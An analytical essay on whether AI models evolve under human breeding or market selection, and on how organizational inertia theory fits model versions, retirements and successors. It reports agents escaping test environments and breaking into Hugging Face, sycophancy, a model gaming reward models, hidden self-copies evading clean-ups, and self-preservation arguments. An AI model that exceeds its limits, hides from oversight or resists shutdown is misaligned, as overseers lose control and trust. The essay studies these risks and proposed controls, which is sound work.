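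Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the breeders of AI are companies, regulators and consumers, who all push for systems that are obedient, helpful and cooperative, even to the point of sycophancy. He also argues that deceptive behaviour lowers a model's chances of survival, because developers retrain models that show it. However, sycophancy contradicts OpenAI's published rules, so it is an odd example of breeders getting what they want. Retraining also removes only the deception that developers detect.

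Boudry and Friederich compare AI with nuclear energy and aviation, two other risky technologies that companies have developed under competition. Aviation suits their case well, since airlines compete fiercely and competition has not made flying reckless. But airlines don't set all their own criteria. The United States government kept certifying aircraft after it deregulated fares and routes in 1978. The comparison supports domestication where someone outside the market can keep unsafe products out.

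Boudry and Friederich also leave aside instrumental convergence, a separate reason to expect self-preservation. A capable system with almost any goal has reason to keep running, because it can't achieve the goal once someone has switched it off. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry says that this argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. Instrumental convergence doesn't depend on market selection, so either it or Hendrycks's evolutionary argument could be right even if the other is wrong.

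Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs would pose a grave danger to human societies if they "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two kinds of selection. In breeder selection, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In ecosystem selection, the criteria arise from an open environment and human control erodes. The three researchers worry that AI could drift from breeder to ecosystem selection, and they think this could happen fairly soon.

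Tierra, a long-running computer experiment, illustrates ecosystem selection. Small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and nobody decides which should win. Parasites evolved that exploited other programs, and then other parasites evolved that exploited the first ones.

It is less clear whether developers control which traits survive in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent research system. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Agents that do well can become the basis for further versions. Müller and colleagues think methods like this are gradually moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people still decide which agents reproduce, because they chose the tests, which consist of fixing bugs and solving programming exercises.

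They disagree partly because they don't distinguish control over who makes the copies from control over what decides which copies spread. Someone can have either kind of control without the other.

| Population | Who makes the copies | What decides which copies spread |
|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | Breeders | Breeders' wishes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Software | Coding tests that people chose |
| Closed commercial model | Its developer | The developer's tests, customers' purchases and rivals' releases |
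| Model with published weights | Anyone who downloads it | The wishes of many separate users |
| Tierra | The programs themselves | Competition for memory and processing time |

Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeding is safe. Farmers bred cows to give more milk and maize to grow bigger cobs, and neither change made the cow or the maize harder to control. AI developers select for intelligence, and according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Müller and colleagues expect this to make AI systems better able, and more likely, to deceive people and escape control.

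Boudry points to chess computers, which developers have selected for playing strength for decades. They now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control. This is a good counterexample to the idea that skill of any kind brings a wish to dominate. It is weaker evidence about agents with tools, because a chess program can only make chess moves. An agent with access to a company's email and cloud accounts has many more ways to exceed its instructions, and a more capable agent can find more of them. Boudry's exchange with Müller and colleagues contains no measurements of whether more capable agents exceed their instructions more often.

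### When control is incomplete

Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect control over AI reproduction would favour the systems best at getting round it. Antibiotics have a similar effect in medicine and farming, where they kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones.

Suppose an agent has 10,000 unauthorized copies, 100 of which are good at hiding. A clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the hidden ones, leaving 99 ordinary copies and 50 hidden ones. The share that hides well has risen from 1% to about 34%. After a second clean-up it is about 96%, but only 26 copies remain, so the clean-ups are working. But if each surviving copy becomes four before the next clean-up, the hidden copies double from one clean-up to the next, while the ordinary ones almost vanish.

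Imperfect control over AI systems is dangerous mainly when the systems that escape it can reproduce. A retired model stored on a developer's servers cannot reproduce, nor can a commercial model that only its developer copies. This supports Boudry's view that present systems are far from a feral state. It also explains why Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralized and absolute.

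Boudry thinks even feral AI would probably lead to an arms race rather than a catastrophe. People have fought computer viruses for decades without either side winning for good, and he expects well-behaved AIs would help hunt down the feral ones. Computer viruses are an easier case, though, because most copy themselves without variation for selection to act on, as Boudry and Friederich note.

### The exchange of July 2026

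Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in July 2026. He argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close AI was to a dangerous Darwinian regime. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that human-controlled breeding can go wrong too, because breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour. Tests of behaviour easily miss rare failures.

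If an agent fails catastrophically in one job out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of showing no such failures. Once customers give the agent a million jobs a day, it will fail this way about ten times a day.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry largely concedes the point but says it was true of all breeding until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But a dog breeder's mistake shows up in one litter at a time, whereas a developer may deploy the same weights to millions of customers within days. Developers therefore have less time to notice a bad trait before it is widespread, though they can withdraw a model much faster than breeders could get rid of a breed.

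Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that the ability removes one obstacle to a shift from breeding to an ecosystem.

In practice, Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues less than the rhetoric suggests. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that precaution can itself cause harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. Yet he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

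### Control over copies without control over criteria

Competition can leave a developer little choice about which traits to copy, even if it controls every copy of its model. Imagine two developers with equal sales. One sells an agent that asks for approval before any risky step, and its sales grow by 3% a month. The other sells an agent that rarely asks, and its sales grow by 8% a month. After two years, the agent that rarely asks has about 76% of the market, though both developers still control all their copies. If the cautious developer then drops the approval requests to keep up, the trait disappears completely because people deliberately chose to remove it.

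Boudry would call this domestication, and it fits his definition. He answers the problem of many selectors by arguing that most breeding has worked this way, with thousands of farmers and dog owners following their own preferences. He thinks this variety makes all AI less likely to converge on one type. He also accepts that people may breed AI for harmful traits, as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, but he attributes the harm to human motives such as profit.

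Variety protects only against pressures that differ between customers. Some people want a warm chatbot and others a terse one, so the market may well supply both. But if nearly every business customer wants lower costs and fewer interruptions, thousands of independent buyers will favor the same traits as effectively as a single buyer would.

The tobacco comparison also supports Hendrycks more than Boudry seems to intend. Cigarette makers controlled every step of production, and addictiveness spread anyway. The fact that people chose it matters to a regulator, who can fine or persuade them, but it matters much less for predicting which traits will spread. Hendrycks has the stronger argument on this narrower point, because competition can still set the selection criteria when humans control copying. This doesn't mean the criteria will favour selfish or power-seeking systems. That depends on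 what customers reward, and a business has good reason to avoid an agent that ignores its instructions.

### Does the danger depend on selfishness?

In *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*, Ramsey and Tao reject the assumption behind most of this debate, that selfishness is what makes evolutionary AI dangerous. Accuracy collapsed in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market even though no agent had anything to gain from being wrong, which gives Ramsey and Tao some support.

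Boudry says that current AI systems have no drives of their own, and that a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. The first claim may be true, but it matters less if the concern isn't selfishness. The second is too strong. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o partly because users in a trial liked its answers. A model that misleads people in ways they enjoy can therefore have a better chance of release, whether or not it has any such aim.

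Boudry also quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, rather than on "whole systems facing survival pressures". This is a good description of training but a weaker one of the market, where developers release and retire whole model versions.

The worry about market selection is easier to investigate if it doesn't assume that models are selfish. Researchers can check whether versions that sell better are also less accurate, harder to monitor or more likely to exceed their instructions, but it is hard to measure whether a model has interests.

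### A model held back and a promise withdrawn

OpenAI rejected a finished model before customers could choose whether to use it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within the limits on what it was allowed to do in internal tests. This is a very pure case of breeder selection, since the company set a criterion, tested the model against it and withheld the model when it failed.

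The decision to wait probably cost OpenAI money. If the new model would have raised the company's third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion by 5%, waiting would cost about $500 million a quarter. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so it would lose less by waiting than a company with nothing else to sell.

It is also unclear how far OpenAI was resisting the market. Companies that give an agent access to their systems don't want it to exceed its authority, and OpenAI had admitted two months earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI and its customers may have been applying much the same criterion. A model that customers wanted but that mainly harmed other people would be a harder test of developers' control.

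OpenAI could retrain the model until it stays within its limits on the test, but this would select for any model that passes, including any that behave well only in situations that resemble the test. Müller and colleagues described this weakness of judging a system by its outward behaviour.

Competition more clearly affected a safety commitment at Anthropic. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A rewritten version took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

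The old pledge depended on Anthropic's own safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic still decides whether to make each copy of a model, but its response to an unsafe model depends partly on how close its rivals are, which it doesn't control.

A small example shows why a careful developer might release a risky model. Two developers each decide whether to release one. If both hold back, each earns 6. If only one releases, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. If both release, each earns 4. Each developer earns more by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and earn 4 instead of 6. A fine of 3 for releasing would make holding back the better choice, because a developer that released would earn 5 instead of 6 if the other held back, and 1 instead of 2 if the other released. The institutions that Hendrycks recommends would likewise change what competition rewards.

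The revision is weaker evidence than a changed product would be, because it changed a promise and does not show that Anthropic has released a model the old policy would have stopped. Anthropic could also argue that a pause would only send customers to less careful developers, so the revised rule might lead to a safer mix of models in use. In making that argument, Anthropic would be accepting Hendrycks's premise that one careful developer can't set the selection criteria alone.

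Other cases are harder to interpret. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users protested, but retired it six months later. It also released GPT-6 Astra even though the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than before, but no public evidence shows that pressure from rivals was the reason.

These cases suggest that large developers still control copying and can veto a model, but competitors and customers influence when developers use that veto. Two companies' decisions within one year are too few to estimate how often the veto fails.

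### Signs that control is passing

Developers would be losing control over the criteria if they regularly released models that failed their own tests, or loosened those tests soon after a rival's launch. Outsiders could look for this if companies published their release criteria in advance and recorded every exception. The record would need to include the reason, because a company might also loosen a test that was poor.

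Loss of control over copying would look different. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest asking whether an agent and the software around it form a working evolutionary loop. They list five properties to check:

- the system can start new instances of itself or of other agents;
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later instances;
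- it can vary them, for example by rewriting instructions or merging models;
- something favours some variants over others, such as revenue, engagement or success at avoiding detection;
- it has access to browsers, cloud computing or other resources outside itself.

Many ordinary products have some of these properties. An office agent may have a memory and a browser, and every product faces some market selection. The combination matters most when nobody reviews it. A company might let one agent hire others for small jobs, keep the instructions of those that earn the most and rewrite them for the next round. The company is still breeding agents if a person approves each change, but without that review, its employees have handed the copying over to the hiring agent and may no longer know which traits it rewards.

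People can keep control even when software makes the choice. OpenRouter's software picks a host for many requests, partly on price, but it follows a rule that people wrote and can change. Self-modification becomes selection only if several revised versions compete and the winners leave more copies. Continual Harness, a system that Rana and Singh cite, doesn't meet this condition, because it has an agent revise its own prompt, skills and memory during one long run.

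When agents escape from a test environment, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face breach, that is also not evolution unless they leave lasting copies that vary and compete. Such an escape would still violate the kind of limits Rana and Singh want developers to meet before release. They propose that agents should be unable to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves unsupervised, that developers should be able to revoke any variant, and that shutdown tests should cover unfamiliar conditions.

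Rana and Singh also want developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records, which would show where each prompt, memory, tool and model merge came from. An auditor could use them to count how many of the configurations in use a person had approved and how many another agent had chosen, and then compare the two groups. If the configurations chosen by agents led to fewer requests for approval or were harder to switch off, and their share was growing, developers would be losing control over traits they still believed they were selecting.

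## Does the theory of inert organizations fit AI products?

A developer may be unable to change its models freely, even if it decides which ones to copy and release. Hannan and Freeman expected reliability to make organizations inert, changes to an organization's core to be risky, and inertia to grow with age and probably with size. But their theory is about people who work together, and it may not apply to a trained model, which is a file of numbers.

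### Reliability without inertia

Hannan and colleagues list four kinds of process that slow change in an organization: its units depend on one another, its members come to see existing arrangements as right, interest groups defend their positions, and people need time to learn from feedback. A model's weights contain no interest groups or settled customs. A provider can copy the weights exactly, store them, and run an old version beside its successor. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, it kept the model available through its API.

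Running two versions side by side also weakens the mechanism that makes change dangerous. In the 2003 model, a unit misses more opportunities while it reorganizes. In simplified form, the expected number of extra missed opportunities is

L = λD(m₁ − m₀)

where λ is the rate at which opportunities arrive, D is the time spent reorganizing, m₁ is the chance of missing an opportunity during that time and m₀ is the chance at other times. Suppose 100 opportunities arrive each week, a reorganization takes ten weeks, and the chance of missing one rises from 5% to 20%. The organization misses 150 more than usual. A provider that tries a new model on 2% of requests for the same ten weeks, and leaves the rest with the old one, would miss about three.

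As with pinned versions, a provider can offer reproducible weights without being slow to change. But the service can change even when the weights don't. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company twice shortened GPT-5.2's standard thinking time in early 2026, and accidentally shortened a longer setting before restoring it, all without changing the model's name.

Mistral, a French developer, made a larger change when it moved its chatbot to a new interface in September 2026. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compared the chatbot's answers on the 14 days before the switch and the 16 days after it. For five of the eight quantities measured, the daily values after the switch were all higher or all lower than any daily value before it. The chatbot's judgments became more cautious, although users saw little more than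 a renamed option. People who need repeatable behaviour from a finished product therefore rely on the provider not to change it.

### Easy to replace, hard to edit

A model does resist change in one sense. Its developer can replace the whole model in a day, but can't easily change one behaviour without affecting others. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) reports that there can be many negative flips even between two models that differ only in the random values their training started from.

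*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measured how much results on individual questions change between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Xu and Wu put 900 test questions to each model 50 times. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference passed a statistical test. When they randomly shuffled the results between versions, the procedure found no false changes.

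GPT-5.5 scored higher on average than GPT-5.4 on all three sets of questions, which covered specialist knowledge, difficult mathematics and following instructions. Yet it did reliably worse on 5% to 8.3% of the questions in each set. On the 300 instruction-following prompts, it did better on 34 and worse on 25, and the average rose by only 1.9 points. Xu and Wu chose tests that these models sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so everyday work may change less.

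Even such small rates matter to a company that uses a model for many jobs. If each of 20 jobs had an independent 8.3% chance of getting worse, the chance that at least one would get worse would be about 82%. The company also can't rely on checking only the answers that look doubtful. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined several updates on six benchmarks and found that no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, predicted which answers would get worse.

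This looks much like the intricacy and structural opacity in Hannan and colleagues' later theory. One change affects many behaviours, and nobody can foresee exactly which. But customers bear much of the burden of adjusting, whereas in the theory it falls on the organization that made the change.

### Who fails when the model changes?

Hannan and Freeman counted basic technology among an organization's four core features, so replacing a model should raise the risk of failure. There is some support for this in the software that customers build on models. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes in which programmers moved their software off models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired. An estimated 82% of these moves came after the shutdown date, and the median move came 39 days after it.

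Not all of that software was broken in the meantime. People who read a sample of the late moves classed 40% as repairs to software in use and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage. Some failures were hard to notice because the software hid the error, as when a program that identified animal breeds kept answering "Golden Retriever".

The provider lost few of these customers. Among moves whose description named the new model, only 8% were to another provider, and a further 16% added a second provider. Customers whose software had broken were no more likely to switch. However, Kim could count only projects whose programmers recorded a move. This leaves out projects that shut down when their model disappeared, so the data provide little evidence about how often a model's retirement ends a customer's product.

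Comparing a provider's own users before and after a new model is unreliable, because companies usually change several things at once. In *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, Tribbia (2026) says the problem may be intractable even with conventional experiments, and proposes comparing users who get different quality from the same version. The evidence for this method so far comes from synthetic data.

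Randomized tests are still much better than a simple before-and-after comparison, and Meta has published a series of them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company repeatedly replaced the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between August 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight new versions and compared each with the existing one for seven days. Seven of the eight raised engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth. The other, Version 12, left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%.

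Version 12 had learned to score too well on Meta's reward models, which predict what replies people will like. Its replies won 70.7% of comparisons with the previous version according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% according to one trained on internal conversations. Meta now treats such a gap as a warning. Later versions raised engagement again.

These results are evidence against the idea that changing a product's core technology generally harms it. However, they measure engagement rather than reliability. They are also weaker evidence about survival, because a week is too short to detect users who drift away over months, and Meta released only versions that had passed its internal checks.

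A provider can also undo a mistake. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. An airline that has sold half its fleet can't do that. Going back gets harder once customers rely on what the new version does better. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that, in tests of models that judge search results, moving from Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgments, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's.

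### Do age and size add inertia?

The best available evidence shows almost no effect of size, but it uses rough proxies. Kim compared projects by their GitHub stars, which users award to projects they like. When Kim left out catalogues of models, the share of late moves was between 80% and 82% at every level of popularity. But popularity isn't the same as size, since a project with thousands of stars may have only two programmers.

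Experience of earlier retirements made little difference to punctuality either. In 85 projects that went through more than one, 73% of moves were late both the first time and afterwards, though the median delay fell from 45 days to 22. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to make its first move to a new model, then cut that to a couple of weeks with a set procedure for testing and repairing prompts. Similarly, Kelly and Amburgey found that when an airline made one change, it became more likely to make another of the same kind. Practice may make customers better at changing models, which is the opposite of inertia growing with age.

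Complexity matters more. In Kim's data, the median move added six lines of code for an application that only sent prompts, 63 for one with tools or agents, and 693 for one with a fine-tuned model. The last figure is rough because only 62 applications had fine-tuned models, but the direction fits Hannan and Freeman's argument that connected parts slow change.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analyzes about 140,000 conversations that 7,955 people had with OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. Individual users settled on a few ways of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions. Those who used a given phrase in their first five sessions were far more likely to use it later, even after allowing for differences between people. This inertia appears early and then levels off, whereas in the 1984 theory inertia rises steadily with age.

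It may also weaken when the model changes. Among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, phrasing varied more across the move than it had during their last sessions with GPT-3.5. However, these people had chosen to try GPT-4, and sessions before and after a move are further apart in time, so ordinary drift could explain part of the difference.

### Where the inertia sits

How well the theory fits depends heavily on the unit.

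| Unit | What persists | What replaces it | How well the theory fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact weights, for as long as someone keeps them | A successor | Poorly, because reproducible weights are easy to replace |
| Model line | Methods, data, reputation and some manner | Another line | Partly, because successors inherit traits but can differ sharply |
| Product | Name, accounts, saved conversations | A rival product | Partly, because it survives frequent changes of model |
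| Provider | Staff, routines, contracts and equipment | A rival or new owner | Well in principle, but there are too few cases to test it |
| Customer workflow | Code, prompts, checks and staff habits | A rebuilt workflow | Fairly well, especially if it has many connected parts |

One possible explanation for this pattern is that companies replace model weights quickly, while customers' workflows, interfaces and the manner users expect from a model change slowly. Hannan and Freeman define inertia relative to how fast the environment changes, so a workflow that its owner revises once a year would be inert if the available models changed every few months.

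The evidence is strongest for workflows. In 94% of the moves that Kim studied, programmers had to edit the code because they had written the model's name directly into it. Most then put in the new name and left the design alone. But most applications needed only a few new lines, so a late move doesn't prove that moving was hard. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, only about one move in seven was late, even though customers had to rewrite code rather than just rename a model. Many late movers were probably inattentive, and some learned about a retirement from an error message.

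Interfaces are less stable than the hypothesis implies. Besides closing the Assistants API, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that canvas, a tool for editing text and code, would not work with the GPT-5.5 models in ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's manner has changed even more often. The release notes describe five changes to the tone or style of its Instant models between January 22 and May 28, 2026. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored several versions from each developer on 40 personality traits and measured the largest gap between any two versions on each trait. The average gap was 0.26 for ChatGPT models and 0.13 for both Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's models. The GPT-4o protests showed that some users care about a familiar manner, but ChatGPT kept gaining users in 2025, so a provider can change its product's manner repeatedly and still grow overall.

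### How a trait can outlast its model

Existing customers can still limit what a designer does. Suppose a bold new model would attract 8% of non-users but drive away 10% of existing customers, while a model more like its predecessor would attract 5% and drive away 2%. If there are one million non-users and 100,000 existing customers, the bold model gains a net 70,000 customers and the familiar one gains 48,000. If there are instead 800,000 existing customers, the bold model has no net gain, while the familiar one gains 34,000. A larger customer base can therefore make the same provider more cautious, even though its staff could build either model equally easily.

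A successor may have to imitate quite trivial details of the model it replaces. Xu and Wu scored instruction-following both strictly and with some tolerance for differences in format. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on the strict measure but only 0.04 points below it on the tolerant one. A person might not notice an extra line at the top of an answer, but a program that expects only a number could stop working.

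Developers can train for compatibility directly. The 2021 work on backward compatibility describes methods that penalize a new model for errors its predecessor didn't make, or give extra weight to examples the predecessor got right. *MUSCLE* (2024) applied the idea to language models and reduced negative flips while mostly keeping the gains from the update. Negative flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better, which is when customers have the least reason to tolerate them. It is unclear how much leading developers use such methods in their commercial models.

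GPT-4o is still the clearest commercial case of a model being deliberately imitated. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It retired the model but tried to keep part of what those users wanted.

Traits can also pass from one version to the next through training data. At Meta, each new character model learned partly from recent conversations between users and earlier versions. Meta's software generated new replies to those conversations, and the next version trained on the replies that reward models scored highly. The conversations already contained the older version's words, so its habits could influence its successor. But Meta could curb a habit once it noticed it. Emoji use rose sharply around versions 11 and 12, and the company reduced it by changing its training data and its instructions to the people who rated replies.

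A model can inherit another model's style without training. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), when one model took over a conversation from another, its replies shifted towards the earlier model's style. The shift was 6.52 logits (units of log odds) on the study's neural score, and it was almost as large six turns later. On an unrelated new task, it was 1.48 logits. When a third model reworded the earlier replies, the shift shrank by 2.73 or 4.33 logits, depending on which model did the rewording, so much of the effect came from their style. After OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, ChatGPT conversations that began with it continued automatically on newer models. If the same effect occurs there, GPT-5.1 still influences the style of replies in those conversations.

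*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows in a laboratory experiment how long a trait can last when each model trains on the previous one's output. The experiment began with three copies of a small open model, each trained to prefer owls. Each copy continued sequences of numbers, and a filter removed any output that contained words. A fresh copy of the original model then trained on the remaining numbers and generated the sequences for the next copy, and so on for ten generations.

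The first models mentioned owls every time they were asked to choose an animal. The rate was 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten, so from the second generation on it fell by about a tenth of its remaining value each generation. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls too, but their internal activity still showed the shift. A developer who tested only behaviour without that prompt would have thought the trait was gone.

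This setup is quite different from commercial training. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because more of those models' output passed the filter, and every generation began from the same original model. They trained only a small set of added weights, and other researchers have found that the effect disappears when training adjusts all the weights.

A successor model can keep its predecessor's most noticeable habits and still be recognizably different. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) found that text carries detectable signs of which model wrote it, even when the candidates include distilled models (trained to imitate another model) or different adaptations of one base model.

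### Lasting without trying to last

The owl preference survived for ten generations without doing anything to preserve itself, because it was passed on with the numbers. GPT-4 likewise stayed on sale for years because customers paid for it and OpenAI kept it running. Both could last without the model wanting to continue.

Here, a system acts to preserve itself if it chooses an action because the action would keep it in use. Selection could favour this behaviour only if the behaviour varied between versions, carried over to their successors and made customers or developers more likely to keep the versions that had it. The last condition is hard to meet, since most models have little influence over the decision to replace them.

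Coding assistants may have more influence than most AI products over which models get used, because an assistant that helps remove a retired model may also suggest its replacement. Kim found that 43% of the code changes in the study listed an AI coding assistant as a co-author. If assistants built on one model line tended to suggest models from that line, the line could spread even if no customer had compared it with the alternatives. Kim doesn't report which models the assistants suggested.

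Such a bias might arise because an assistant's training data mentions some models more often than others, so it wouldn't show that the assistant was trying to preserve itself. To distinguish the two, researchers could give assistants from several developers the same outdated program and record which replacement each one chose. They could then repeat the test after telling each assistant that its own model would stay in service only if more programs used it. A preference that was equally strong in both tests would probably be a habit. A stronger preference in the second test would be evidence of self-preservation. Market selection would be the cause only if versions with that tendency had become more common because customers or developers kept them.
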